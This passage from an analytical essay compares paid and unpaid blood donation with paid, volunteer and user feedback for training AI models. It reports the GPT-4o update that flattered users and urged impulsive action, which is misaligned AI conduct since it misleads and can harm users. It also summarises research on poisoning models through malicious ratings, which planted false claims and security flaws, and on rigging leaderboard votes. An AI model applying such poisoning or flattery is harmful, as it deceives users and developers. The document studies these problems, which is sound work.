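Two of the three exceptions involved paid donors with a history of donating. When one American blood bank replaced its long-standing paid donors with new unpaid ones, the new donors had far more hepatitis B. A hospital recruited paid platelet donors from people who had already given blood for free, much like the paid panels that some hospitals formed in Titmuss's day. Signs of infection appeared in 4 of 23,975 paid donations (0.017%) and 43 of 27,872 unpaid ones (0.15%). When a critic objected that an earlier report from this hospital gave no rates per person per year, the report's lead author replied that the paid donors gave about five times a year. Giving that often makes their rate per donation look low, but even five times 0.017%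 is below the unpaid rate.

The hospital had already selected and tested these donors, so their low infection rate doesn't prove that payment didn't make them less honest. But if payment generally made honest people hide serious risks, one would expect some sign of it here.

How often people donate can also distort comparisons in the other direction. In one American dataset, people who sold plasma (the liquid part of blood) gave an average of 68 times a year, while unpaid blood donors gave 2.4 times. The two groups' infection rates differed by at most a factor of two per donation, but by up to a factor of 30 per person per year. A developer who measures errors only per comparison could be misled in the same way, because one careful annotator who submits many comparisons can mask the errors of many careless ones who each submit few.

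Donors can also catch an infection from the collection itself. *Commercial plasma donation and individual health in impoverished rural China* (Chen, 2014) reports a survey of 26 villages in Guizhou province, where many poor households sold plasma. In 2006, 37% of the plasma donors had hepatitis, compared with about 7% of residents overall. Chen attributes much of the risk to unhygienic collection, including shared equipment. The donors may have been healthy and honest when they started. Similarly, an agency that sets impossible deadlines can get careless work from annotators who started out willing to be careful.

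### Randomised trials

A randomised trial can avoid many of these problems by choosing at random who is offered a reward. *Incentivizing Blood Donation* (Niza, Tung and Marteau, 2013) reports on seven such studies, with 93,328 participants and rewards worth $3 to $15, and found no clear effect on how many people gave blood. Only two of the studies measured the quality of the blood, and both used existing donors.

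In one of the two studies, blood centres rejected 0.12% of donations at sites that advertised gift cards and 0.14% at sites that didn't. In the other, offering a lottery ticket made no difference to the quality of donations, but offering a free cholesterol test slightly increased the share that were rejected. Perhaps the test appealed to people who were worried about their health, but this is a guess.

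Neither trial tested Titmuss's main fear, that money would attract risky new donors. Such trials also can't fully separate selection from concealment, since an advertised reward may change both who comes and what they tell the staff. To isolate concealment, researchers would have to recruit donors without mentioning money, then tell a random half on arrival that they would be paid if they passed the health questions. Comparing each group's answers with its laboratory results would show whether the promise of money had made people less truthful.

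Economists take a more favourable view of rewards. The University of Toronto Mississauga's *Economic incentives increase blood donations with no safety effects, says UTM research* describes a review of studies in which people received a non-cash reward for turning up, whether or not they gave blood, so someone with a disqualifying illness could admit it and keep the reward. The researchers warn that their findings don't support paying cash for blood. They are right, because paying only those accepted as donors would give people a reason to lie about their health.

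Later reviews haven't settled the matter. According to Kalibatas and colleagues, Bruers's 2021 meta-analysis, *Blood donation and monetary incentives*, found the effect of money on blood quality uncertain and the evidence against paid blood inconclusive. *Platelet Transfusions* (Friedman, Costa and colleagues, 2025), a review of American practice, describes a continuing disagreement. Some specialists want to pay platelet donors to relieve shortages and attract younger people. Others argue that payment would weaken altruism and that the real problem is how quickly platelets expire.

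"Unpaid" has no agreed meaning. American regulators don't count some gift cards or time off work as payment, while the World Health Organization does. *Blood donor incentives across 63 countries* (2023) found that half of the countries surveyed used high-value incentives. A study of paid and unpaid donors may therefore be comparing donors who received cash with donors who received time off work.

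### Applying the findings to annotators

The value of a track record probably carries over best to annotation. A developer could reserve its most important comparisons for annotators whose earlier work was good, regardless of what it pays them. The benefit is likely to be smaller than in Lithuania, though. Laboratory tests detect hepatitis C reliably, and the infection often lasts for years, but an annotator who passed every check in March may be tired or using a chatbot by April.

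The Lithuanian trend could also recur in annotation. If an agency keeps its rates fixed while pay for other work rises, the people who stay may differ increasingly from those it first recruited. Lithuanian donors could refuse the money and still give blood, but few paid annotators would keep working unpaid, so an agency would have no unpaid group from which to learn what its former workers were like.

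The sizes of the infection gaps don't apply to annotation, so the median ratio of eight doesn't mean that paid feedback is eight times as bad as volunteer feedback. Many infected donors didn't know they were infected, while an annotator who clicks without reading knows it. A donor also decides only once per visit whether to answer the health questions truthfully. An annotator can decide to stop paying attention at any point in a day's work, and none of the blood studies measured anything similar.

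Lying about eligibility is a much closer match. A donor who denies having injected drugs is much like an applicant who claims a law degree in order to grade legal answers. An agency could copy the blood drives that rewarded people for turning up, and pay applicants for their screening time whether or not they pass. This would work less well than it does for blood, because a donor who lies to get accepted gains nothing more, while an annotator who does so may gain weeks of paid work.

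## Pay, effort and cheating among crowd workers

Blood services could count infections but rarely learned what donors had concealed. Crowd workers are easier to study because researchers can set tasks with known answers, randomly vary the pay, and count the mistakes. Most of these experiments took place on Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), a marketplace for small online tasks, or on Prolific. Nearly all participants were paid, so the experiments provide better evidence on how different kinds of payment compare than on how payment compares with no payment.

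### Higher pay and better work

In 2009 Mason and Watts offered MTurk workers different amounts for the same tasks. Those paid more did more tasks, but no more accurately. They also thought their work was worth more, and so were no more motivated than those paid less. If annotators behave the same way, a developer who pays more per comparison will get comparisons faster, but not better ones.

In *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork* (2015), Ho, Suri and colleagues found that money can improve quality too. They asked 1,000 MTurk workers to proofread an article with 20 inserted spelling mistakes for $0.50 each. After accepting the job, some workers learned they would get another $1 if they found at least 75% of the mistakes that other workers found. Others learned they would get the extra $1 regardless, and the rest heard nothing about a bonus. Under MTurk's usual conditions, workers offered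 either bonus found 1.3 more mistakes on average than workers offered none. The conditional bonus was cheaper because only about half of the workers offered it earned it.

People worked harder for a bonus they would get anyway. Ho and colleagues suggest this is because workers never regard payment on MTurk as entirely safe. A buyer can reject work and pay nothing, and the rejection also lowers the worker's approval rating. Workers therefore guess how good the work has to be, and higher pay gives them more to lose. To test this, the researchers promised half of the workers their base pay for finding a single mistake. With that promise, workers who had no bonus found 1.5 fewer mistakes, and those with the unconditional bonus found 1.3 fewer.

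Fear of rejection can't be the whole explanation, though. By those averages, even among workers with the promise, those who got the unconditional $1 found about 1.5 more mistakes than those who didn't. Ho and colleagues did not test that difference, so some of it may be chance. Some workers may not have trusted the promise. Others may have felt that better pay deserved better work, which is roughly the opposite of crowding out.

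The size of the bonus matters as well. In proofreading, a $0.05 bonus had almost no effect, whereas an extra $1 led workers to find about 1.4 more mistakes. Ho and colleagues think this explains why earlier studies disagreed. One of them had offered only $0.03 on top of $0.30 and found little improvement. In *The Effects of Performance-Contingent Financial Incentives in Online Labor Markets* (Yin and colleagues, 2013), bonus size made no difference to quality or effort, but even the smallest bonus was four times the base pay, and there was no group without a bonus. Changing the bonus between two successive tasks did affect quality and effort. An agency that cuts its rates mid-project might therefore get worse work than if it had paid the lower rate from the start.

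A very small bonus can lead to worse performance than no bonus. Ho and colleagues recount an experiment by Gneezy and Rustichini in which college students answered questions from IQ tests. Students offered a tiny bonus for correct answers did worse than students offered none, while those offered a large enough bonus did better.

Bonuses don't help with work that people can't do better by trying harder. When Ho and colleagues asked workers to transcribe recordings of people with heavy accents, accuracy was about 75% without a bonus and not significantly different with one. Workers who spent longer did no better. In proofreading, workers found 0.42 more mistakes for each extra minute they spent. Comparing chatbot answers involves both kinds of work. Extra time can help an annotator discover that the statute in the landlord letter doesn't exist, but it may not help them decide which letter sounds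 warmer.

Clear instructions may improve annotators' work more than extra pay does. In *Improving Task Instructions for Data Annotators*, Laux, Stephany and Liefgreen (2024) asked 307 people on Prolific to judge whether the building entrances in 100 photographs were barrier-free for a wheelchair user. One group got precise rules: no steps, a doorstep of at most 2 cm, and a handrail on any ramp. A second group got a looser version of those rules, and a third got only the general standard that a wheelchair user must be able to enter without help. Some people in each group could earn £3 on top of the basic £4.50 if at least eight of ten randomly chosen answers were right.

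Accuracy was 85.6% with the precise rules, 76.8% with the looser ones and 74.9% with the general standard. The bonus made much less difference, raising accuracy from 78.2% to 80.1% overall. Its effect was statistically significant only among people who had the precise rules.

The scoring favoured people who were given the precise rules, because one of the researchers had used those rules to decide which answers were correct. Someone with only the general standard might reasonably think that a ramp without a handrail was usable, and would lose a mark for it. A developer who grades annotators against criteria it hasn't told them will make the same mistake, and count honest disagreement as bad work. The comparison between people with and without a bonus is fairer. Those with a bonus spent 27% longer on each photograph, so they were apparently trying harder, and they scored about two percentage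 points higher.

### Lying to qualify

Some paid work is open only to people with a particular background, which gives others a reason to claim that background falsely. The blood studies couldn't separate the effect of this temptation from the effect of money attracting a certain kind of person. Fernandez Lynch, Joffe and colleagues (2019) separated the two in *Association Between Financial Incentives and Participant Deception About Study Eligibility* by randomly assigning which answer would earn the money.

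In one study, 2,275 members of a nationally representative American panel took part in a one-minute survey about vaccines. The invitation stated the payment but not who qualified. When they opened the survey, some people were told they qualified only if they had received a flu vaccine in the past six months, and others only if they had not. In a control group, anyone who had ever had any vaccine qualified, so nobody gained by lying about flu vaccination.

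In the control group, 52.2% reported a recent flu vaccine. The figure rose to 63.1% when a "yes" paid $5 and fell to 46.5% when a "no" paid $5. If 47.8% of people had not had the vaccine, the extra 10.9 percentage points of "yes" answers mean that about 23% of those unvaccinated people lied. Across all the groups, the estimates ranged from 10.5% to 22.8%. A few of the people counted as lying may have been unsure whether their last injection was five or seven months ago and chosen the answer that paid.

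The control group also received $5, so payment alone can't account for the lying. People lied when the money depended on their answer. The experiment is the best evidence so far that a payment rule can make otherwise similar people less truthful. People lied about as often for $5 as for $10 or $20, but $5 is already generous for a minute's work, and the experiment didn't test stakes of a few cents.

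Fernandez Lynch and colleagues also checked whether people who lied to get into the study gave distorted answers afterwards. Attitudes to vaccines did not differ significantly between people who had a reason to lie and people in the control group who reported the same vaccination status. This is weak reassurance, because at most about one in six of the people admitted had lied, and the answers of the honest majority would have masked much of any distortion.

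In four studies on MTurk, Chandler and Paolacci (2017, *Lie for a Dime*) found that most people answered screening questions honestly, but a substantial number misstated details such as their demographics or the products they owned in order to qualify. They concluded that if few applicants qualify, even a small share of liars can outnumber those who honestly qualify.

Suppose that 10,000 people apply for a study and 100 of them, or 1%, qualify. If 3% of the other 9,900 lie, 297 impostors get in and make up about 75% of the 397 people admitted. If 10.5% lie, the lowest estimate from the vaccine experiment, impostors make up 91% of those admitted. If half of the applicants had qualified, a 3% rate of lying would have produced 150 impostors among 5,150 people admitted, or about 3%.

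Wessling, Huber and Netzer describe a study for which one of them advertised on MTurk for people who had written more than ten Yelp reviews. Almost 900 workers began the study, and all but 33 dropped out when asked for a screenshot as proof. Some who left may have been genuine reviewers who wanted to keep their accounts private or couldn't be bothered, so the number who qualified was probably higher than 33.

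*Making Better Use of the Crowd*, a tutorial for machine-learning researchers, calls it a myth that crowdsourcing platforms are full of people out to cheat, and cites research that found crowd workers basically honest. That is consistent with other researchers' complaints about impostors, because most crowd workers can be honest even when most participants in a particular study are not.

An agency that recruits attorneys or physicians from a large online pool faces the same problem, because few people in the pool will have those qualifications. It can ask for proof. It can also ask applicants about their background before revealing which jobs are open, so that they don't know which qualifications to lie about.

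### Answers written by chatbots

The first estimates of how often crowd workers use chatbots date from the summer of 2023. In *Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) paid MTurk workers $1 to summarise the abstract of a medical paper, or about $15 an hour by their estimate. They trained a program to distinguish older, human summaries from ChatGPT's, then ran it on 46 new summaries by 44 workers. It labelled 33% of them as machine-written on a cautious setting and 46% on a looser one. The sample was small, so the 95% confidence intervals are wide, together spanning 20% to 61%.

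Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2023), in *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, repeated the task on Prolific that July and estimated that about a third of workers had used a chatbot. They then randomly assigned 720 other workers to nine versions of the task. Without any restriction, an estimated 27.6% used a chatbot. Directly asking workers not to use one lowered this to 24.0%, showing the abstract as an image, which they couldn't copy as text, lowered it to 21.5%, and doing both lowered it to 15.9%. Asking people only to use their own words had no clear effect. Afterwards, only 11 of the 31 workers who had left clear traces of ChatGPT admitted using it.

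The machine-written summaries were better by one measure, keeping 40% of the key terms in the original abstract compared with 31% for the human ones, but they also resembled one another more. This similarity matters a good deal to a buyer who wants a range of human views, though little to one who only wants good summaries.

These estimates are now out of date, and more recent ones vary greatly between platforms. For *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) surveyed people about drones and privacy in July and August 2025. They paid $15 an hour on both MTurk and Prolific, and accepted only people in the United States with an approval rate above 98%. They suspected chatbot use when a participant admitted it or showed telltale patterns of copying and pasting.

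| Version of the survey | Platform | People | Suspected chatbot users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, five minutes | Prolific | 50 | 8% |
| Longer, ten minutes | Prolific | 50 | 2% |
| With a request not to use AI | Prolific | 50 | 0% |
| Basic, five minutes | MTurk | 49 | 83.7% |
| With copying and pasting disabled | MTurk | 51 | at least 27.5% |

(The last figure comes from reading the answers and other records, since nobody could copy or paste normally.)

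The three Prolific results differ by four people at most, so the apparent benefit of asking people not to use AI may be chance. The gap between the two platforms is far too large to be chance, and pay can't explain it because the hourly rate was the same on both. About 41% of the people who took the basic survey on MTurk had closely related internet addresses, but nobody on Prolific did, so a few operators may have been running many accounts. The gap probably reflects who uses each platform and how well it keeps cheats out.

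The MTurk result also weakens the case for trusting a worker's track record. An approval rate above 98% shows only that earlier buyers accepted the work, and they may not have noticed that a chatbot did it.

Disabling copy and paste on MTurk reduced suspected chatbot use, but 29% of people then gave useless answers, such as "yes" to an open question or "traffic jam" to one about data policy. About 14% returned no keystroke data, which suggests they tampered with the survey's code to get around the restriction.

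For *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026), Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues surveyed 155 researchers between August 2025 and March 2026. Of the 100 who had collected written answers from crowd workers, 44 had seen signs of chatbot use. The share was 60% among researchers with more than five years' experience of crowdsourcing, who may be better at spotting machine-written text or may have run more studies. These figures don't show what share of the answers machines wrote, because a researcher who noticed one suspicious answer counts the same as one who noticed thousands.

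Nearly two-thirds of those 44 researchers treated unusually fast work as a warning sign, but speed isn't a reliable guide. *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work* reports that workers who admitted using a chatbot in the 2023 experiment on Prolific took about 22% less time. But Xu and Malkin's suspected users typically took about ten minutes, compared with six for other people, although that difference could be due to chance. Of the 44 researchers, 57% excluded suspect answers, while 14% kept some in the data with no special treatment. Nine of the 155 admitted using AI on parts of this survey too, so the practice isn't limited to people on low piece rates.

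All of these studies concern written answers, and none measured how often annotators let a chatbot choose between two responses. The usual evidence would be incomplete for such comparisons, because someone who copies both responses into a chatbot and clicks on its choice never pastes anything back. However, a chatbot saves less effort on choosing a response than on writing a paragraph, so annotators may have less reason to use one for short comparisons.

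Xu and Malkin found that only 67% of suspected chatbot users passed a simple multiple-choice reading question, compared with 91% of other participants, even though three leading chatbots all answered it correctly. They think some people pasted in chatbot text for the written answers and clicked carelessly through everything else. Nearly all of the suspected users were on MTurk, so the difference may partly reflect the platform. But if their explanation is right, a developer who finds machine-written comments from an annotator should also distrust that annotator's comparisons.

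### OpenAI's contractors

Annotators for the best-known chatbots also use AI at work. In September 2026 Cox reported that contractors on OpenAI projects had lost their jobs for using it. One contractor said this was the surest way to be dismissed, and that reviewers had caught "tons" of people in a group of thousands. Another shared what looked like a termination letter questioning the "authenticity" of their work. This contractor said they had wanted "a little boost" and felt no joy in the job. Mercor, which had hired two of the contractors, told Cox that it immediately removes anyone it catches.

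The people who check this work rely on their own judgement. An internal document that Cox obtained forbids them to use AI-detection software, because it is unreliable, and tells them to consider the overall pattern of someone's work. They look for repeated words, too many dashes and very fast completion. Such judgements can be mistaken. When two people rated the answers in Xu and Malkin's survey, they missed 11 participants whom the other evidence had flagged and suspected six whom it had not. Some of the dismissed contractors may have done nothing wrong, and some contractors who used chatbots presumably still have their jobs.

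This evidence doesn't show how common the practice is. "Tons" of people in a group of thousands could mean 1% or 20%. Cox interviewed four contractors, and the article invites others to get in touch, which is more likely to attract people with a story to tell than a typical sample. Even a complete count of dismissals would include only the cheating that reviewers noticed. A rise in dismissals could mean that more people were cheating or that reviewers had become better at catching them.

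The contractor who described choosing the worst answers on purpose had worked on models for various companies, which Cox doesn't name. One anonymous account can show at most that such sabotage happens, but it is more informative about motive. The worst answer earns the same money as the best, so a wish for easy money could explain this person's random choices but not the deliberately bad ones. The contractor told Cox they had felt guilty at first about doing this kind of work. They also wanted to sabotage the models, so a higher flat rate would give such a person no reason to stop.

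People can also become fairer when they know their choices will train an AI. *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*, from Washington University in St. Louis, describes five experiments by Treiman, Ho and Kool, published in 2024, each with roughly 200 to 300 people. Participants played the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a few dollars and the other accepts or refuses. If the second player refuses, neither gets anything. Some participants believed their decisions would teach an AI to play. They were more likely than the others to seek a fair share, even when it cost them money, and they kept doing so after the researchers told them the training had ended.

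The players gave up a dollar or two to do what they thought was right, so money did not simply override their other motives. But they stopped behaving as they normally would, and an AI trained on their choices would learn to play more fairly than people normally do. A developer might welcome that, or might have wanted to know how people really behave. Kool warns that the team didn't ask about motives, and that the players may have been acting on a natural dislike of unfair offers. An annotator could give up much more, since careful work may cost hours of pay.

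### Payment or working conditions

Agencies may be responsible for some of the carelessness that buyers see in paid workers. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, published by the Communications Workers of America, reports a survey of 160 data workers in the United States. Their median wage was $15 an hour, for a median of 29 paid hours a week. Two-thirds spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and only 30% said they were paid for that time. Someone with median pay and hours who also waits eight unpaid hours a week effectively earns less than $12 an hour. The union campaigns for these workers, and its sample may overrepresent dissatisfied ones.

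Time pressure is a plausible cause of bad work, though none of the experiments tested it directly. More than half of the workers who had a time estimate for each task told the union that it was often too short to do the task accurately. Paying by the item also pressures workers to hurry, even without a deadline. In Laux and colleagues' experiment, people with a bonus took 3.14 seconds per photograph and people without one took 2.47. At a fixed rate per photograph, the slower pace would cut hourly earnings by about 21%. An hourly wage removes that penalty, but it also removes a reason to keep working, so the buyer has to check that people are doing the work.

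Training matters too. In the union's survey, 87% said they regularly received tasks for which they lacked adequate training. Higher pay won't help workers who don't know what the buyer wants. In the wheelchair experiment, precise instructions gained 11 points over vague ones, while the bonus gained only two, though a typical developer would probably gain less than 11 points from clearer rules.

The evidence that low pay leads to cheating or poor work is weaker than one might expect. People lied about vaccines as often when the pay was $5 as when it was $20, and suspected cheating differed greatly between Prolific and MTurk even though the pay was equal. Higher pay improved proofreading, but not performance on the tasks that Mason and Watts set. Ho and colleagues suggest that higher pay didn't help in the earlier studies because the tasks were easy or because workers already knew from the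 instructions how good their work needed to be. Low pay could still do harm gradually by driving careful people into other jobs, but experiments that last a few minutes can't detect this.

Weak checks have the most evidence against them. Proofreaders found fewer mistakes when finding just one was enough to earn their base pay, and people lied about vaccines when nobody could verify the answer. Participants in both experiments were randomly assigned to a rule, so the difference can't come from the kind of people who took part. These results favour the economists' view that buyers get bad work when they pay for the wrong thing. They also support part of Titmuss's case, because some people who would otherwise have told the truth lied once money depended on their answer.

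Dislike of the work is the hardest cause to measure. The only evidence here is two contractors' remarks to a reporter, one about joyless work and one about sabotage. Both contractors were already doing the job, so their remarks can't show whether payment weakened an earlier interest in the work or they never had any.

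## Feedback from volunteers and users

If payment causes dishonest feedback, unpaid feedback should be more honest, much as blood from unpaid donors usually carried fewer infections. AI developers get unpaid feedback from volunteers, who join a project because they want to help, and from users, who press a button while doing something else. Volunteers are more like the donors Titmuss admired. Researchers have compared volunteers with paid workers on the same tasks.

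### The same task with and without pay

Planet Hunters is a website where volunteers help astronomers find planets around distant stars. The volunteers study graphs of a star's brightness over about 35 days and draw a box around any dip that a passing planet might have caused. In *Volunteering vs. Work for Pay*, Mao, Kamar and colleagues (2013) gave MTurk workers 1,000 graphs that volunteers had already examined. Astronomers had added artificial dips to 250 of them, so the researchers knew the right answers.

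The experiment randomly assigned 356 workers to earn about 2 cents per box, 3.3 cents per graph or 8 cents per minute. Pay never depended on accuracy, and average earnings were similar across the three groups, at $4.80 to $5.58 an hour.

| Group | Boxes that were right | Dips found | Boxes per graph | Seconds per graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteers | 65.6% | 51.8% | 1.25 | about 50 |
| Paid per box | 63.5% | 48.5% | 1.90 | 28 |
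| Paid per graph | 66.0% | 45.4% | 1.38 | 21 |
| Paid per minute | 71.3% | 49.7% | 1.35 | 35 |

(The volunteers' time isn't comparable, because their version of the task could include extra questions.)

The volunteers found slightly more dips than any paid group, but workers paid by the minute drew fewer false boxes, so neither group was clearly better. The volunteers did better as the dips became harder to see, perhaps because they included keen amateur astronomers, some of whom wrote their own analysis software, while the paid workers had only a short tutorial.

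How workers were paid mattered more than whether they were paid. Those paid per box drew 41% more boxes than those paid per minute, yet found no more of the artificial dips. The type of payment was assigned at random, so it must have changed what people reported. They weren't necessarily lying. Mao and colleagues had suspected beforehand that someone paid for each dip might unconsciously see more of them. An annotator paid for each fault found in a chatbot's answer could develop the same bias.

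Workers paid by the minute could easily cheat, since the program ended a session only after three minutes without activity. They were inactive for about 15% of the time, compared with 10% in the other paid groups. When the researchers asked why people had stopped, many said they were unsure of the quality of their work. Some feared rejection, but others seem to have wanted to give the buyer good data.

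Other comparisons favour volunteers more clearly, though knowledge may explain the difference better than pay does. In *Comparing Generic and Community-Situated Crowdsourcing for Data Validation*, Rubya, Numainville and Yarosh (2020) asked people to check online listings of Alcoholics Anonymous meetings. Unpaid members of an online recovery community were more accurate than ordinary MTurk workers, who often couldn't tell a weekly meeting from another kind of event. The researchers spent $6,000 on two months of advertising to reach the volunteers, or $13.33 a person, compared with about $3.13 for each ordinary MTurk worker, including the platform's fee. *Performance of Paid and Volunteer Image Labeling in Citizen Science* reports a similar gap in quality for images of wetland loss off Louisiana, although the MTurk workers labelled more images on average.

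Volunteers may also do better because the bad ones leave. In *Quizz*, Ipeirotis and Gabrilovich (2014) used online advertisements to attract unpaid people to quizzes on subjects such as disease symptoms. People who answered badly soon gave up, while those who answered well stayed and contributed far more. The researchers also hired workers, paying some 5 cents a question and others by the hour, with a bonus for good scores. Many of the paid workers kept going even though they did barely better than chance.

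This is a selection effect that operates during the work, after recruitment. The comparison exaggerates it somewhat, because the advertisements appeared on health websites and so reached people who already knew the subject. But the paid workers' persistence is easy to believe, since leaving would have cost them money. A developer can recreate some of the effect by removing annotators who fail gold questions.

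Even a reward with no cash value can keep unreliable contributors working. When Ipeirotis and Gabrilovich showed unpaid quiz participants a running total of their correct answers, the number of answers rose by about 9%. But the total useful information, calculated from the number and reliability of each person's answers, fell by about 2%. They think the running total also encouraged participants who were bad at the quiz.

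### OpenAssistant's volunteers

Many comparisons between chatbot responses have no right answer, unlike questions about planets or quizzes. The closest volunteer counterpart to paid feedback is OpenAssistant, an open project that asked the public to write conversations and then rate and rank the replies. *OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023) reports that more than 13,500 volunteers took part. They produced most of the dataset's 161,443 messages, in 35 languages, and 461,292 quality ratings.

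That is an average of about 34 ratings per volunteer, but a small number of people did a large part of the work. In a survey of 270 contributors, 89% were male and the median age was 26. The organisers advertised the survey on the project's chat server, so it probably missed people who had contributed once and left. Still, a model trained on these rankings would learn mainly the preferences of a narrow group, even if every ranking were honest. A developer who pays annotators can at least recruit people from the missing groups.

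The volunteers seem to have had the kind of motivation that Santy and colleagues hope for. About 96% of the survey's respondents were glad they had contributed, although 41% found the tasks repetitive. The project also gave volunteers points and a place on public leaderboards. It withheld some of the points for a reply until other volunteers had judged the reply, and deducted points if they called it spam. Moderators had a private "Trollboard" that ranked contributors by the complaints and bad ratings they had received.

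In a sample of 74,781 messages from finished conversations, volunteers or moderators had deleted 3,422, or 4.6%. Deleting a message also deletes every reply below it, including good ones, so this isn't the rate of bad contributions. Few messages can have been deleted for abuse, since a program that detects offensive language gave even the deleted messages low scores on average. Kilcher and colleagues suggest factual errors and poor grammar as other reasons.

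Some OpenAssistant volunteers pasted in text from ChatGPT, even though the guidelines told them not to. The organisers banned those they caught and deleted their contributions. They also searched for phrases such as "as a large language model", but they warn that some machine-written text probably remains. The volunteers weren't paid by the item, but they may have wanted points, or thought that ChatGPT's answer was better than their own and that they were helping. Unpaid contributors can therefore submit machine-written feedback too, though OpenAssistant's figures can't show whether they do so less often than paid ones.

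### Flattery and the thumbs-up button

Santy and colleagues argue that the best human data comes from what people do naturally, without payment or artificial constraints. By that standard, a user's thumbs-up should be excellent evidence, because the user asked a real question, had a use for the answer and gained nothing by pretending to like it.

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made it excessively flattering. The model also endorsed users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company finished the release on Friday 25 April, concluded by Sunday that something was wrong, and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

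OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes the sycophancy of a model update partly to users' ratings. The company trains its models on several weighted reward signals, and this update added one based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. It adds that users' feedback can favour agreeable answers.

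Adding users' ratings as a new signal could push a model towards flattery even if every user rates honestly. Suppose the main signal scores a frank answer 1 point above a flattering one, and users' ratings score the flattering answer 2 points above the frank one. If users' ratings have 10% of the weight, the frank answer leads by 0.7 points (0.9 × 1 minus 0.1 × 2). At 40%, the flattering answer leads by 0.2 points, and training pushes the model towards flattery.

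Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that anyone manipulated the ratings. Users apparently liked being agreed with and rated answers accordingly. Because they shared this mistake, or perhaps just this taste, collecting more ratings would only have made the signal more consistent. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". A user who enjoys hearing that their plan is brilliant may rate the answer highly and regret the plan a month later.

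Users' opinions also misled OpenAI when it tested the model. A small group of users tried the update before release and seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for flattery and released the update based on the users' response. It later described this as "the wrong call". The user trial was unlikely to catch the flattery, because it relied on the same kind of approval that had helped to cause it.

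It is unclear how much of the flattery came from the thumbs data, because OpenAI changed several things at once, including how the model used its memory of past conversations, and published no measurements that separate their effects. OpenAI was also explaining its own mistake, although its account seems fairly candid because it blames the company's judgement more than its users.

### Votes and ratings given in bad faith

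An unpaid rater can also have a private reason to cheat. A high place in Arena's public ranking is good publicity for a model's developer. Two studies from 2025 estimated how many dishonest votes it would take to change the ranking. They used simulations to avoid disturbing the real site.

*Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) estimates that changing a model's rank takes roughly a thousand votes, though the number varied a lot. Moving one model from fourth place to fifth took only 163 votes, while raising another from fifth to first took 3,127. An attacker would have had to submit about 206,000 prompts to cast that many votes, because the chosen model appears in only a small share of the site's comparisons. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) describes a more efficient approach that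 could improve a model's rank with hundreds of new votes on top of about 1.7 million existing ones, of which 500 votes would be 0.03%.

Arena's operators said in the first study that they knew of no real attempt to manipulate the ranking. They already limited how fast people could vote and blocked bots, and they were adding logins. A ranking is also easier to disturb than a trained model, because models ranked next to each other can have almost equal scores and a few votes may swap them.

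Dishonest ratings can change a model too. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) let the attacker only write prompts and rate the answers, as any user can. Many experiments on poisoned preference data also let the attacker write the answers. They trained a small model with 7 billion parameters on 2,000 ratings, including 200 malicious ones that promoted the false claim that an imaginary animal existed. The model chose that claim in 5% of multiple-choice questions before training and in 51% to 65% afterwards, depending on the version of the attack. Its score on a general knowledge test barely changed.

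Another trial used false financial news. With 100 malicious ratings among 10,000 ordinary ones, the model chose the false statement 73% of the time, compared with 34% without them. One determined user could easily produce 100 ratings.

The attack was much weaker when the model had to answer in its own words. At the volumes used in most trials, its open answers about the imaginary animal and the news did not change. The researchers needed 5,000 malicious ratings in a set of 10,000 to get the false claim into 16% of open answers. Code was an exception, with the chosen security flaw appearing in 60% of open answers after only 200 malicious ratings in 2,000. Hillel and colleagues think it is easier to make a model favour something it already knows how to do than to teach it a new falsehood.

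The training method also mattered. The main trials used a method that learns from single thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings. With DPO, which learns from pairs of answers, the reported effect was only about 11% on multiple-choice questions and 5% on open ones. The researchers call the results of the two methods comparable, but DPO appears to have been a good deal more resistant. They had no access to the filters that commercial developers use, so the danger to a large chatbot could be smaller.

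### What payment adds and what it removes

Paying people per answer gives them a reason to hurry, and any payment gives them a reason to continue with work they do badly. Payment may also bias an honest person's judgement towards whatever earns the money, as it apparently did for the workers paid per box. Volunteers have weaker incentives of this kind, although points and leaderboards can recreate some of them.

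A developer has more control over people it pays than over volunteers or users. An agency can check an annotator's identity, mix in gold questions, ask several people to judge the same pair of answers, and dismiss anyone whose work is bad. Most of these checks are impossible for a thumbs-up in a private conversation. Usually only one person rates the answer, nobody else knows what they wanted from it, and a user who loses an account can often open another. Volunteer projects fall in between. OpenAssistant, for example, had three people rank each set of replies and could ban contributors, but it had no wages to withhold. Even paid workers can be hard to identify, as the clusters of related internet addresses on MTurk suggest.

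Other faults occur with or without pay. OpenAssistant's volunteers and OpenAI's contractors both submitted chatbot text as their own. A saboteur can rate answers from a free account or take a job as an annotator, though the job carries more risk of discovery. Lambert notes that paid annotators also tend to favour flattery. Paying people to recheck the answers that users liked would therefore help only if they were told to look for flattery and mark it down.

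## Whether pooling dilutes bad inputs or spreads them

Paid annotators, volunteers and users all submit some bad records, and some of these will get past a developer's checks. Once the data is pooled, the many good records may outweigh the few bad ones. But one bad record could also affect everyone who uses a model trained on the pool, just as one infected donation can contaminate a whole batch of pooled plasma.

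Pooling can dilute bad inputs under some conditions and spread them under others. The result depends on whether harm increases with the share of bad records or with their number, whether annotators make their mistakes independently, and whether honest records cover the same situations as the bad ones.

### How errors cancel out

The argument for dilution goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet's jury theorem, published in 1785. Under the theorem, as Kohli (2026) explains in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, if each voter is right more often than chance and votes independently, a majority becomes more accurate as the group grows, and approaches certainty.

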